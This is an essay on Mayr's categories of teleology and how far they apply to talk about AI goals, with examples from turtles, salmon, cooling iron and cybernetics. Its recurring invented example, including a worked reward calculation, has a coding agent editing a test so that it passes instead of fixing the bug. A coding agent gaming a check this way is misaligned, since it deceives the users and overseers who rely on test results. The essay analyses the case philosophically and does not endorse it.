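# Teleomatic, teleonomic and adaptive goal-directedness as categories for purpose-talk about AI

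## Why biologists sorted purpose-talk into kinds

Teleology is the explanation of things by the ends or purposes they serve. In *What Makes Biology Unique?* (2004), the evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr gives the example "The turtle swims to the shore in order to lay her eggs", and defends such sentences against philosophers who wanted to be rid of them. People talk about artificial intelligence in much the same way, as in "the coding agent edited the test in order to make it pass", where a coding agent is a language model that can open files, change them and run commands. Mayr held that the word "teleological" had covered several quite different things. From 1974 onwards he gave them separate names, including *teleomatic* for processes that run to an end state by physical law, *teleonomic* for processes controlled by a program, and *adapted* for features that natural selection has favoured.

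The sentence "The turtle came ashore to lay her eggs" shows why biologists needed more than one word for purpose. It may mean only that there is a regularity, in which she reaches a beach and lays eggs even when a current has pushed her off course. It may mean that her nervous system holds instructions that steer her ashore, or that she has some picture of the nest and wants to get there. A biologist might well mean that, among her ancestors, the females that came ashore to lay left more surviving young than those that did not. A reader in 1800 could have taken it to mean that the Creator had arranged matters so. Different facts would refute these readings. For example, moving the turtle about in a tank tests the regularity but tells us very little about her ancestors.

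The sentence about the coding agent also has several possible meanings. It might mean that the agent's edits usually end with a passing test, or that its training rewarded passing tests however they were achieved. It might mean that something inside the agent encodes a passing test as the state to bring about. It could also mean that the user wanted the test to pass and the agent was only a tool. Anyone deciding whether to trust the agent with other files would want to know which meaning is correct.

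### The trouble with future goals

Causes come before their effects, but a goal lies in the future. When a turtle starts swimming ashore to lay her eggs, she has not yet laid them, so the laying cannot cause her to swim. The philosopher Justin Garson gives the example of a kidney, which must already be part of the body before it can filter blood. How, then, can its capacity to filter explain why it is there? Philosophers call this the problem of backwards causation. The problem is harder when the goal is never reached. If a shark kills the turtle a hundred metres from shore, she never lays the eggs, yet it is still true that she was swimming ashore to lay them.

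In 1988 Mayr collected four complaints about teleological language: that it implies backwards causation, brings in a special life-force, conflicts with mechanistic explanation, and attributes minds to things that have none. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996, revised 2026) still begins from these four. Colin Allen and Marc Bekoff added in 1995 that critics also think teleological claims are untestable.

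These worries had a history. William Paley's *Natural Theology* (1802) argued from the fit between living parts and their uses to a benevolent designer, and biology had no better account of adaptation until Darwin published the *Origin of Species* in 1859. Natural selection removed the need for a designer, but appeals to a life-force lasted longer. In the early twentieth century the embryologist Hans Driesch still explained development by an "entelechy", and the philosopher Henri Bergson explained evolution by an *élan vital*. Mayr knew both men's work well, since their major books were the only ones he carried during two and a half years in New Guinea, and by the time he came home he had rejected both.

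Mayr's reply to the causal objection was that a program encodes the goal of the turtle's swim, so the goal does not lie in the future. Mayr (1992), in *The Idea of Teleology*, insists more than once that the program is a material thing that exists before the swim begins. Intentions also answer the objection. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, explains that when a person acts for a goal, the cause is the person's present intention to bring the goal about. For the kidney, the filtering that explains today's kidneys is the filtering that earlier kidneys did in earlier bodies. Each explanation cites something that comes first. The best reason for keeping the cases apart is that this prior cause differs in each, and the evidence for a program in a turtle's nerves looks nothing like the evidence for a history of selection.

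### Two distinctions inside the word

"Teleology" can mean a form of explanation, in which a thing's end accounts for its existence or behavior. It can also mean the phenomenon to be explained, that some things behave as if aimed at an end. Hennig (2011), in *Teleonomy*, argues for keeping the two apart, and reads Colin Pittendrigh, the biologist who introduced the word "teleonomic" to biology in 1958, as wanting the same. One practical reason is that researchers have to identify a phenomenon before they can explain it, and a description that assumes a theory fails if the theory does. Paley and Darwin could agree that eyes are for seeing while disagreeing about why eyes exist. Similarly, a tester might establish that a coding agent finds another way to pass a test when someone blocks the first, and still not know why it does so.

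A thing can also have a purpose in two ways. A knife is for cutting because somebody made it or uses it to cut. Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, calls this extrinsic purpose and contrasts it with the intrinsic purpose of an organism, whose activity serves its own growth, survival and reproduction. Plato described a divine craftsman shaping the world towards a good outside it, while Aristotle placed a developing animal's goal within the animal. Kant sharpened the contrast in 1790 by noting that organisms grow, repair themselves and reproduce, which the artefacts of his day did not do. Nahas thinks that twentieth-century biology, including Mayr's, went wrong by modelling organisms on machines, because a goal has to be some agent's goal and the machine model leaves out the agent.

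The distinction is needed for AI whether or not that criticism is right. A language model is an artefact, so it has extrinsic purposes, those of the company that built it and of the people who use it. The company's product plans can't settle whether the model also has a purpose of its own.

### Mayr's five senses

Mayr's mature list, in the 2004 book, has five entries.

- **Teleomatic processes** reach an end state through physical law alone, as a red-hot piece of iron cools to the temperature of the room.
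- **Teleonomic processes** owe their goal-directedness to a program, as a bird's migration does.
- **Purposive behaviour** comes from an animal's own representation of its goal, as when a pride of lionesses splits up to cut off its prey.
- **Adapted features** are structures that exist because selection favoured their effects, such as the heart or the eye.
- **Cosmic teleology** is a supposed drive in the world as a whole towards progress or perfection.

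A single turtle can illustrate several of these kinds. Her swim ashore is teleonomic, and her flippers are adapted features. If she dies on the way, her body sinks or drifts like any other object, which is teleomatic. Whether she ever behaves purposively depends on what turtle minds are like. Mayr found his clearest cases of purposive behaviour in mammals and birds.

Mayr was slow to accept purposive behaviour as a category. His 1992 paper lists only four categories and leaves purposive behaviour out because he thought words like "intention" brought human psychology into the study of animals. In the October 1997 interview *Changing ideologies*, he said he had long ignored purposive activity because it bothered him and he had thought it strictly human, but research on animal behaviour had changed his mind.

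Mayr rejected cosmic teleology outright, mostly on fossil evidence. Its main scientific form was orthogenesis, the theory that an inner drive pushes evolution along straight lines. In the 1940s George Gaylord Simpson, Bernhard Rensch and Julian Huxley showed that the fossil record, examined closely, lacked the perfect series the theory required, and that no known genetic mechanism could produce them. Mayr added that selection often leads to fatal dead ends and keeps changing direction, which is hard to reconcile with a plan. He thought competition among species was enough to explain the apparent climb from bacteria to mammals.

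Mayr also had a weaker argument against cosmic teleology. He wrote that removing the kinds of teleology that science can explain "leaves no residue", so cosmic teleology does not exist. But he wrote this in 1992 about a list of three explicable kinds, which left out purposive behaviour, and again in 2004 about a list of four that included it. The case against cosmic teleology survives, since the fossil evidence does not depend on the list. Still, the omission suggests some caution about treating Mayr's categories as complete, particularly when classifying AI, which he never had in view.

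Mayr and his chief philosophical opponent, Ernest Nagel, both assumed they could tell which things are goal-directed, and argued only over what makes them so. Okasha questions that assumption. Perhaps people project goals onto nature, in which case some statements about purpose are useful fictions. Kant thought something similar about organisms.

### The machine-learning terms

Most current AI systems, including language models, are *neural networks*. A network is a long calculation that passes numbers through layers of simple units to produce other numbers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable factors, the *weights*, adds up the products and passes on a result. A language model takes in text encoded as numbers and outputs a probability for every word, or piece of a word, that might come next. The weights determine the mapping from inputs to outputs, which researchers call the *policy*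 and write as π_θ(a | s), the probability that a system with weights θ takes action a in situation s.

Nobody sets the weights by hand; training finds them, and it needs a number to go by. In *supervised learning* every example comes with a right answer, and the *loss* measures how badly the network's output missed it. A common loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the right answer, so a probability of 0.5 costs 0.69 and a probability of 0.01 costs 4.6. *Gradient descent* works out, for each weight, how the loss would change if that weight went up slightly, and then moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

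θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

Here L is the loss, ∇L is the list of those slopes, and η sets the size of the step. Training repeats the step many times. Language models are first trained this way, with the actual next word of existing text as the right answer.

*Reinforcement learning* trains a system without showing it correct answers. The system acts, a scoring rule assigns a number called the *reward* to what happens, and training makes the actions that led to high reward more probable. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (2025) describes the usual theory as having two separate parts: a representation of the state of the world and a reward function for how desirable that state is. The paper proposes that both parts might instead develop together from an agent's goal.

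Suppose a coding agent faces a hard bug and earns a reward of 1 whenever the test passes. At first it attempts an honest repair nine times in ten and otherwise edits the test. Repairs make the test pass one time in ten, while edits always do. Over 100 attempts, the 90 repairs earn 9 rewards and the 10 edits earn 10, so the probabilities shift towards editing, even though nobody asked for edited tests. This shift doesn't require the network to represent a passing test or reward, because the reward goes to the procedure that adjusts the weights and need never be an input to the network.

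Some philosophers think the training method matters a good deal for purpose-talk. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, argues that systems trained by reinforcement learning are agents, unlike those trained by supervised learning, because only reinforcement learning is sensitive to what an output is good for. Current language models are hard to classify this way, since developers commonly train the same weights by next-word prediction and then by reinforcement learning.

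So when someone says that the coding agent edited the test in order to make it pass, the purpose might belong to any of three things. The first is the training process, which altered the weights before the agent saw this file. The second is the behaviour of the trained policy, its weights now fixed, as it edits the file. The third is the agent's apparent goals, which an observer attributes to it from what it does, whether or not anything inside encodes them. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) is part of a research programme on apparent goals that tries to state mathematically what it means to treat a system as if it were an agent. In this invented case, a log of rewards can show what training favoured, but not whether the finished agent represents a passing test as something to bring about.

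## End states reached by physical law (teleomatic processes)

A piece of iron at 500 °C, left in a room at 20 °C, cools to 20 °C and stays there. A stone dropped into a well falls until it hits the bottom. Both end states are predictable, but neither the iron nor the stone contains an instruction to reach them. Mayr called such processes *teleomatic* because they reach their ends automatically. On his definition, natural laws and outside conditions regulate a teleomatic process, and it is end-directed only "in a passive, automatic way". The laws most often responsible are gravity and the second law of thermodynamics, by which heat passes from hotter things to colder ones. The process ends when it has used up whatever was driving it, as when the iron reaches room temperature, or when something blocks it, as the bottom of the well does for the stone.

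### End points and goals

Mayr wanted to separate two meanings of *telos*, the Greek word behind "teleology". The telos of a fertilised egg is the adult it grows into, and Mayr considered this a real goal because the egg already contains the instructions for an adult when growth begins. But writers had also used *telos* for the point where a process stops, such as the end of a rainstorm or the day that follows night. By that standard, a river would be teleological because it runs into the sea. Mayr therefore used "goal" for what a process is directed at and "end point" for where it stops, and held that teleomatic processes have only end points. A rough test is whether it makes sense to ask what a process is for, which it doesn't when lightning strikes one tree and not another.

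The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce had earlier suggested the word "finious" to express the tendency of inorganic processes towards a final state, because he thought "teleological" too strong for them. The word did not catch on. Mayr, who quoted the suggestion, classified most of Peirce's finious processes as teleomatic.

Some philosophers denied that teleomatic processes differ from teleonomic ones. Eve-Marie Engels argued that a stone released from the hand falls predictably, so it is "programmed" to fall, just as a bird is programmed to migrate. Nagel had argued the same way about radioactive decay. Mayr replied that Engels would have to describe a stone that falls in the mountains and kills somebody as programmed to kill. This reply is weak, since Engels could say that the stone was programmed only to fall. Mayr's reply about uranium is better. Every lump of uranium decays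 by the same laws, at a rate determined by the material, while programs are specific and often unique, so that a turtle and a thrush travel to quite different places even though they consist of much the same substances.

Specificity can't be the whole difference between teleomatic and teleonomic processes. A bowl's shape brings a marble to one particular spot, and that shape is specific to the bowl, since a potter could have made a plate from the same clay. To avoid counting the bowl as teleonomic, Mayr also needs his claim that a program is coded information.

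### Iron that returns to its course

Suppose that the iron's excess temperature, meaning the number of degrees by which it is hotter than the room, halves every ten minutes. Its temperature after t minutes is then

T(t) = 20 + 480 × 2^(−t/10)

At minute 20 the iron has cooled to 140 °C. Somebody then quickly heats it to 340 °C with a blowtorch and walks away.

| Minute | Left alone (°C) | Reheated at minute 20 (°C) |
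|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 500 |
| 10 | 260 | 260 |
| 20 | 140 | 140, then 340 |
| 30 | 80 | 180 |
| 40 | 50 | 100 |
| 60 | 27.5 | 40 |
| 80 | 21.9 | 25 |
| 100 | 20.5 | 21.3 |

The blowtorch delays the iron by about 14 minutes but doesn't change its final temperature. This is *persistence*, the return to a course after a disturbance. The iron also shows *plasticity*, since it reaches the same end from different starting points. If it came out of a freezer at −40 °C, it would warm to −10 °C in ten minutes and to 5 °C in twenty, and would still settle at 20 °C. That final temperature isn't stored anywhere in the iron, and in a room at 5 °C the iron would settle at 5 °C instead.

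People usually recognise a goal by persistence and plasticity. A turtle pushed sideways by a current turns back towards the beach, and a coding agent that can't pass a test one way may try another. The iron shows both signs without any program, so it would score highly on a numerical measure of goal-directedness that counted only those signs, whether the measure was meant for animals or for AI systems.

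### Negative feedback as a definition of purpose

A well-known attempt to define purpose by behaviour came out of wartime engineering. The mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The project failed, but *The Birth of Cybernetics* recounts that it led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as behaviour that narrows the gap between the present state and an intended one.

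In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow classify behaviour, which they define as any change in a thing relative to its surroundings. They call behaviour active if the thing itself supplies the energy, and purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a final condition. They reserve "teleological" for purposeful behaviour under negative feedback, in which the remaining error, the gap between the thing and its goal, controls what it does next. Their example is a torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism. They thought bodies work this way too. A patient with a damaged cerebellum, asked to bring a glass of water to the mouth, swings the hand in wider and wider arcs and spills it, much as a badly adjusted steering machine overshoots further with each correction.

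The cooling iron fits the core of this definition uncomfortably well. If E is its excess temperature and t is in minutes, the halving rule amounts to

dE/dt = −0.069 E

When the iron is 480 degrees above 20 °C, it loses about 33 degrees a minute, and when it is 120 degrees above, it loses about 8. The correction is faster when the error is larger, and it always moves the temperature towards 20 °C. An engineer designing a simple temperature control might well choose the same equation.

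Requiring purposeful behaviour to be active does not exclude cooling iron. Hot iron supplies the heat it gives off, having stored it in the furnace, so its cooling ought to count as active. Cold iron warming up takes its energy from the room, so its warming ought to count as passive, but it would be odd if only the cooling could have a purpose.

A more promising defence is that purposeful behaviour needs signals from the goal. A torpedo picks up a faint sound from the ship and turns using its own motor and rudder, so the information about the error and the power to correct it come from different sources. In the iron, a single flow of heat supplies both. This difference is real, and the 1943 definition was probably meant to capture it. But it concerns the internal workings of the torpedo and the iron, and Rosenblueth and colleagues had set out to classify behaviour without considering internal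 structure.

Defining goal-directedness by feedback also leaves out some behaviour that plainly has a goal. A snake strikes at a frog too fast for its eyes to correct the movement, so the 1943 paper had to class the strike as purposeful but not teleological. Okasha mentions a salmon swimming home to a stream that has dried up, so the goal no longer exists and cannot provide a signal. According to Mayr, feedback helps an animal reach its goal more precisely, but goal-seeking is characterised by having a mechanism that starts it.

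### Nagel's conditions and the marble

Nagel still wanted a single definition to cover people, animals and machines. In lectures at Columbia University in 1977, he defended what he called the system-property view, on which a system is goal-directed because of how its parts are organised. His main example was the water in human blood, which stays at about 90 per cent. If it rises, the kidneys remove water faster, and if it falls, the muscles release more into the blood. The system is persistent because it makes up for a long drink or a hot afternoon, and plastic because it can return to 90 per cent from above or below.

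A marble in a bowl is also persistent and plastic. It rolls to the bottom from any point on the side, and does so again after a push. Nagel did not want to call the marble goal-directed. He saw that if persistence and plasticity were enough, "well nigh all processes" that restore an equilibrium would count as goal-directed, and the term would be too broad to be useful.

So he added a third condition, *orthogonality*, which he took from the systems theorist Gerd Sommerhoff. As Bedau explains in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, the variables governing a goal-directed system must be independent of one another. The value of one variable at any instant must be "compatible with any value of the other variables" at that instant, so long as all of them stay within certain bounds. If x can take any value in a range X, and y any value in a range Y, then every pair (x, y) must be possible.

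For the marble, x might be its position and y the force pulling it back. At an angle θ up the side of a round bowl, gravity pulls a marble of mass m back along the surface with a force of mg sin θ. For a ten-gram marble at 30 degrees, that force is about 0.05 newtons and can have no other value. Not every pair of position and force is therefore possible, so the marble fails the test, as Nagel wanted. Blood seems to pass because, as far as chemistry goes, blood that is 92 per cent water is compatible with kidneys that remove water quickly, slowly or not at all.

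The condition does not say which variables must be independent, however, and Bedau considers the possibilities in turn. If any two independent variables are enough, the condition excludes an ideal marble in a fixed bowl but admits one in a bowl that floats on a pond and is rocked by waves. If the system needs two independent forces that restore the end state, as the kidneys and muscles do for blood, the condition admits a pendulum with a steel bob swinging above a magnet, though nobody thinks the magnet gives the pendulum a goal. Requiring the two forces to be coordinated would exclude this pendulum, but it would also exclude the kidneys and muscles, since each responds only to the state of the blood and not to the other.

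Nagel excluded the marble because the forces disturbing it and the forces restoring it depend on each other. But they also depend on each other in a healthy body. The kidneys work harder when there is more water in the blood, and this dependence is what regulation consists in. The philosopher Andrew Woodfield pressed this objection, and Nagel replied that one should disregard any dependence that the system itself brings about. His example was the Watt governor, a pair of weighted arms that spin with a steam engine, spread as it speeds up and so reduce the steam. When the governor is disconnected, any engine speed can occur with any spread of the arms, so the laws of nature alone do not connect the two.

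Bedau replies that the dependence between the marble's position and the force returning it to the bottom comes partly from the bowl's shape. Breaking the bowl removes the dependence, just as unhitching the governor does. The same is true of the cooling iron, which can be 480 degrees hotter than the room and lose almost no heat if it is sealed in a good vacuum flask. So the marble fails Nagel's original condition, but so do the kidneys, and both pass the repaired version.

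Another proposed requirement, that the link between disturbance and correction not be too simple or direct, also fails to exclude pendulums from goal-directed systems. Bedau imagines hanging the pendulum from a balloon by a rubber band, powering its magnet from a distant waterfall and letting traffic on the Golden Gate Bridge set the rubber's temperature. This pendulum meets the requirement but is no more goal-directed than an ordinary one.

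Bedau's own explanation for why the marble has no goal is that its behaviour does nobody any good. If an animal used a similar marble in a bowl-like organ to keep its balance, the marble would roll exactly as before, but its rolling would contribute to a goal because it would serve the animal, which can be better or worse off. Bedau offers value as a necessary condition, not a complete definition. The condition accounts for the examples rather well, but it makes the answer depend on something outside the moving parts. When a smith waits for iron to cool so that she can pick it up, the cooling benefits her and is part of what she is doing, so the iron has an extrinsic purpose even though its physics is unchanged.

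Okasha's more general objection to defining goals by behaviour is that behaviour rarely settles what the goal is. The iron might be "aiming" at 20 °C, at the temperature of the room or at a state in which no heat flows. While the room stays at 20 °C, the iron would behave the same way whichever of these was its goal. Moving it to a room at a different temperature would rule out 20 °C, but no experiment could separate the other two, because heat stops flowing exactly when the temperatures match. Okasha concludes that it is better to give up defining goals by behaviour and look inside the system. I think the case against Nagel's project is strong enough to justify this.

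### Whether a clock is automatic

Nagel also criticized Mayr's category directly. Okasha reports his objection that if automatic processes are not goal-directed, then neither are the workings of a clock, which Mayr had wanted to count as goal-directed. Suppes (2012), in *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures*, adds that Nagel thought it hard in general to tell teleomatic processes from teleonomic ones.

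Part of the objection rests on the word "automatic", which seems to fit both a clock and cooling iron because both run without supervision. Mayr used the word to mean that natural law and outside conditions account for the whole process. They do not explain why a clock's minute hand goes round once an hour, which also depends on gears whose sizes somebody chose.

The best reply, though, is to accept that clocks are not teleonomic. In 1974 Mayr had suggested extending "teleonomic" to artefacts that people fix to get a wanted result, such as loaded dice. He withdrew the suggestion after criticism, and by 1992 he considered human artefacts "only analogs" of teleonomic systems. There are also reasons to exclude clocks besides rescuing Mayr's theory. Rosenblueth and colleagues attributed purpose to a torpedo but not to a clock, because a clock's movement has no final condition to reach. *Four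 false dichotomies in the study of teleology* (McShea and Babcock, 2024) points out that a mechanical watch that has fallen behind stays behind until somebody resets it. Telling the time is the purpose of the people who make and wear watches.

Nagel's example exposes a gap in Mayr's categories. Mayr drew them up for nature and had no special place for machines like clocks. A clock has no goal of its own, but it is not much like cooling iron either, because the arrangement of its parts explains much of what it does.

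### Goal-directedness by degrees

The biologist Daniel McShea, by contrast, thinks the marble is goal-directed, though only just. In *Teleology*, he proposes that all goal-directed systems share one physical arrangement, in which a smaller thing moves or changes inside a larger field that directs it. A homing torpedo moves through the sound spreading from a ship, and a bacterium swims through a chemical gradient, where the concentration of food rises towards its source. The field extends all round the food, so the bacterium can recover its course when it strays (persistence) and can start from anywhere inside the field (plasticity). The size of the field explains both abilities without anything in the future having to act on the present.

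*Goal Directedness and the Field Concept* (Babcock and McShea, 2023) describes sea turtles using the earth's magnetic field to find the beach where they hatched. The turtle's brain enables her to follow the field, but on the paper's account only the field carries information about which way to go. The paper also cites an experiment on dung beetles, which roll their balls of dung away from the pile in a straight line so that other beetles can't steal them. Beetles that could see the Milky Way kept straight, but beetles lost their way when researchers fitted them with small shields that hid the night sky.

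"Field" here covers any physically extended structure that acts consistently on something inside it, including the sloping bank that directs rain into a lake. Gravity in a bowl qualifies, and the air around the cooling iron seems to as well, since a field may direct changes of state as well as of place. Gradient descent, which moves a network's weights downhill on the loss, is another obvious candidate.

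Mayr's boundary then becomes part of a continuous scale. Babcock (2023), in *Teleology and function in non-living nature*, puts a falling rock near the bottom, a ball in a bowl slightly above it and a torpedo well above both. He accepts that the rock's fall is teleomatic, but says that teleomatic processes are still goal-directed. He thinks people deny this because they understand falling rocks too well. Nagel similarly admitted that people before Newton might very well have counted a pendulum as goal-directed. Suppes quotes an earlier passage in which Nagel observed that pre-Newtonian physics treated falling bodies and rising smoke as goal-directed too.

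Babcock supports the point by imagining that scientists discover a law that predicts the movements of food-seeking microbes almost perfectly. The microbes would seem less mysterious, but they would still recover from disturbances and find food from many starting points, so it would be strange to conclude that they had never been goal-directed. This argument works against anyone who thinks that a physical explanation rules out a goal. It does not count against Mayr's view, because he insisted that everything a program does obeys physical law, and he excluded the rock because it has no program.

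Field theorists have offered two measures of how goal-directed a thing is. Babcock suggests that goal-directedness increases with persistence and plasticity. McShea and Babcock count the levels of nesting and the number of nested systems running side by side. A dung beetle has many levels, with cells inside organs inside a body, and separate systems for steering, smelling out food and regulating its body, whereas a marble is a solid object in a single field.

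The cooling iron shows that these measures can give conflicting rankings. It returns to room temperature from any starting temperature and after any number of disturbances, while a bacterium that drifts out of its gradient loses the signal it was following. The iron might therefore outrank the bacterium on persistence and plasticity, though it ranks with the marble on nesting.

The lower end of the scale is also unclear. McShea describes a helium balloon that somebody moves three centimetres to the left. The atoms inside keep moving at random, but on average they shift three centimetres with the balloon. He does not want to call such an atom teleological, although it too wanders within something larger that directs it. The only apparent reason to count the marble but not the atom is that the marble comes to rest at a definite place, and Mayr thought that having an end point was not enough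 to make a process goal-directed.

Babcock and McShea anticipate the objection that their theory is too broad. They reply that the concept of a field is no more permissive than the concept of a mechanism, which biologists readily use. Their theory does explain one case that feedback cannot. The turtle can still head for her beach after a storm has washed it away, because the magnetic field that guides her remains.

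But they also say that a field is necessary but not sufficient for goal-directedness. The Milky Way shines on stones as well as beetles, and a grain of sand in the bacterium's gradient does not swim towards the food. Since the field is the same for the sand and the bacterium, the difference must lie inside the organism, which is where Mayr looked for a program.

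## Behaviour controlled by a program (teleonomic processes)

Mayr called a process or behaviour *teleonomic* if it "owes its goal-directedness to the operation of a program". The process must have a goal and, as Okasha spells out, it stops when it reaches that goal. It must also be guided by a program that existed before it began. The goal may be a bodily structure, a physiological state, a place or a final act such as mating, so the category is broad enough to include a tadpole's growth into a frog, a bacterium's movement towards oxygen and a salmon's return to the stream where it hatched.

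Mayr's first definition of "teleonomic", from 1961, covered "systems operating on the basis of a program". He later dropped "systems" and applied the word only to processes, because having a goal implies moving towards it. Junger (1993), *A Selection of Passages from Ernst Mayr*, reproduces the later passage. Mayr's example, which Nahas discusses, was a torpedo, which may pursue a ship once somebody fires it but isn't pursuing anything in storage.

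### How a program removes backwards causation

An Atlantic salmon hatches in a small stream and often lives there for a year or two. While young, it learns the chemistry of its home water through *imprinting*, a kind of early and lasting learning. It then feeds at sea for two or three years, often thousands of kilometres away, and comes back. According to *Differential expression of olfactory genes in Atlantic salmon*, it often returns to the spawning bed where it hatched.

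Suppose that a salmon hatches in 2020, leaves its stream in 2022 and heads home in 2024. On the way upriver it comes to a fork and takes the left branch, which leads to its stream. Its arrival hasn't happened yet, so how could the arrival explain the turn? On Mayr's account the explanation runs forwards:

1. The salmon inherited instructions to learn the smell of its home water and, years later, to follow it.
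2. Between 2020 and 2022, the stream left a lasting trace of its smell in the fish's nervous system.
3. In 2024, the program set the homeward journey going.
4. At the fork, water from the left branch matched the trace better than water from the right, and the fish turned left.
5. The fish reached its stream and stopped travelling.

Each step depends only on earlier ones, so the fish's arrival does not explain any of the steps before it. If a seal had caught the fish just above the fork, the explanation of the turn would be the same.

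The trace encodes a kind of outcome, being in water with this smell, rather than a particular arrival on a particular day. *Teleology: A Peircean Critique of Ernst Mayr's Theory* (Hulswit, 1996) explains that Peirce thought all goals were like this. Someone who wants an apple pie wants a pie of a certain kind, so the thing wanted is not a future event and nothing has to act backwards in time. Peirce's solution doesn't mention programs, so the problem of backward causation alone can't prove that goal-directed processes need them. But Peirce also thought that a goal has no effect without ordinary causes to carry it out, like a court without a sheriff. Mayr's program is a material thing inside the fish that could be such a cause.

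### What counts as a program

Mayr defines a program as "coded or prearranged information that controls a process (or behavior)" and brings it to a goal. He says a program contains both a blueprint of the goal and instructions for using the blueprint. A photograph of a finished house would not be a program, because it lacks instructions for building the house.

Mayr's 1974 definition, quoted in Vitale's *The Teleological Program* (2021), was looser. Mayr called it tentative and worded it so as not to separate organisms from machines. Under it, even a clock that strikes on the hour counted as programmed. By 1992 he no longer counted artefacts as teleonomic, yet in his paper of that year he claimed a "strict equivalence" between the programs of information theorists and those of biologists. Vitale finds it paradoxical that Mayr explains teleonomy in organisms by comparing them with computers,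 and then denies that machines are truly teleonomic.

The inconsistency is more serious because Mayr did not think a program's history mattered. He believed natural selection had produced and adjusted the programs of organisms, but he also held that a process would be just as teleonomic if its program came from a single lucky mutation or from individual learning. It is therefore hard to see why a program should be disqualified because a programmer wrote it. A guided missile with its target's position in memory seems to meet Mayr's definition, and the definition is more consistent if he accepts this. The same would be true of a neural network if its weights turned out to be a program.

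### Closed and open programs

In a *closed program*, the DNA contains complete instructions. Mayr thought that most instinctive behaviour in insects worked this way. An *open program* can also take in information the animal acquires during its life. A gosling inherits a tendency to follow its parent but not knowledge of what its parent looks like, so it learns whom to follow from what it meets after hatching.

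The salmon's program is open too, since each fish has to learn the smell of its own stream. Pink salmon spend so little time in fresh water that they presumably have to learn it very young. In *Evidence of Olfactory Imprinting at an Early Life Stage in Pink Salmon*, Bett, Hinch and colleagues (2016) exposed newly hatched fish to phenethyl alcohol, a scented chemical, and found evidence that imprinting happens early.

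Mayr also distinguished programs by where they are. When a male turkey displays to a hen, a program in his nervous system, rather than his DNA, directly controls his movements. His genes directed the building of that program as he developed. Mayr called it a *somatic program*, meaning one in the body. Okasha complains that Mayr defines somatic and open programs in essentially the same way. A program can be somatic without being open, though, since a turkey's nervous system might control his display even if he learned none of the movements.

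Starlings seem to use inherited and learned information on the same journey. Between 1948 and 1957 the ornithologist A. C. Perdeck caught migrating starlings on the Dutch coast in autumn and sent them by plane to Switzerland, where he released 11,247 young birds on their first migration and 3,588 adults. Pot, Visser and colleagues reanalysed the records of ringed birds that were later found in *Revisiting Perdeck's massive avian migration experiments debunks alternative social interpretations* (2024). The young starlings had carried on towards the south-west, on an average bearing of 237°, and reached southern France and northern Spain instead of the area between the British Isles and France where starlings from the Dutch coast normally winter. The adults at first went much the same way, at 211°, but those found in winter had gone north-west, at 293°, towards the region where they had presumably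 spent the previous winter. The adult bearings come from only 12 birds in each season.

Copying other birds looks like a poor explanation for the direction the young starlings took. *Rethinking classic starling displacement experiments* reviews doubts that the direction was inherited, including the possibility that the young birds, being sociable, joined local flocks. Pot and colleagues checked this against old records of starlings ringed in Switzerland. The Swiss birds flew on a more southerly heading, about 215°, and regularly crossed to North Africa, which none of the displaced young birds did. The young birds also did not follow the adults that Perdeck had released with them. Pot and colleagues leave open whether some learning contributes to the inherited heading.

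### Why feedback is not the essential feature

Rosenblueth and colleagues defined teleological behaviour by negative feedback. Mayr agreed that feedback is common. A growing embryo, for example, is always in danger of going off course, and feedback brings it back. But he thought that feedback only helps to carry out a program. It reduces the error in reaching a goal that something else has set. For instance, the temperature of a house depends on the person who sets the thermostat, and a naval officer decides which ship a torpedo will chase.

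Mayr concluded that the essential feature of goal-seeking is a mechanism that starts it. This doesn't quite follow from his examples. A gunshot can start a flock of birds flying without giving them a destination. The officer matters because he chooses the target as well as the moment, so Mayr's argument depends on the stored goal.

The goals of the thermostat and the torpedo belong to the people who set them. For organisms, Mayr put the genetic program in the place of those people, but Nahas argues that a program is itself a kind of artefact and so can have only an extrinsic purpose. Mayr could reply that his definition of a program doesn't require anyone to have written it. That would answer the charge that programs must be artefacts, but the definition would still explain only how a process can be directed at a goal, not what makes that goal the organism's own.

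### Nagel's objections

When a doctor taps the tendon below a patient's kneecap, the leg kicks. Nagel thought that a program controls this reflex but that nobody would call it goal-directed, so control by a program can't be enough to make behaviour goal-directed. According to Suppes, Nagel's reason was that the knee jerk lacks persistence. If someone holds the leg down, the reflex does not raise it in another way.

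Mayr called some reflexes teleonomic. He said the eyelid is clearly programmed to close when something threatens the eye. The knee jerk might be only a by-product of how certain nerves work, as the sound of the heart is a by-product of its pumping. But inherited nerve connections produce both reflexes. If the blink is teleonomic because it protected the eyes of earlier animals, and the knee jerk isn't because it never helped anyone, then whether a reflex is teleonomic depends on its evolutionary history, which Mayr had called irrelevant.

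He could have replied, more convincingly, that a program has to contain a blueprint of its goal, and that the nerves that make the leg kick whenever the tendon stretches may contain an instruction without a goal. But the blink would probably fail the same test.

Nagel also objected to the category of open programs. He found the general idea clear but thought it hard, and perhaps impossible, to say in practice which programs are open. Vitale adds that computing has no distinction between open and closed programs. That seems too strong, because many ordinary programs take a user's name as input and use it later, much as the gosling's program needs input from a parent.

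Nagel's worry is more serious for animals that learn as they go. An experienced starling may rely on landmarks, smells and the earth's magnetic field as well as on inherited timing. Whatever it knew before this autumn's flight can count as part of the program. But if it learns a new landmark halfway and steers by it, it is using information it did not have when the flight began. That information can't belong to a program that came first unless we treat the second half of the flight as a new process, and Mayr's definition gives no rule for when to do that.

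Nagel's main objection was that nobody observes the program. People thought of growth and migration as goal-directed long before they had heard of DNA, so they must have been judging by something else. Mayr admitted that biologists infer the program from what the animal does. Okasha answers that Nagel confuses what a thing is with how people detect it. Doctors recognised measles by its rash for centuries, but an illness is measles because a particular virus causes it.

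Okasha's answer is right, but Mayr still has to find the programs. If the only evidence for a turtle's program is that she reliably reaches the beach, mentioning the program adds very little. Mayr himself complained that believers in a life-force had merely replaced one unknown with another. The salmon is a better case, because experimenters can control what a fish smells when it is young and then test what it responds to later.

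### The genome as a program

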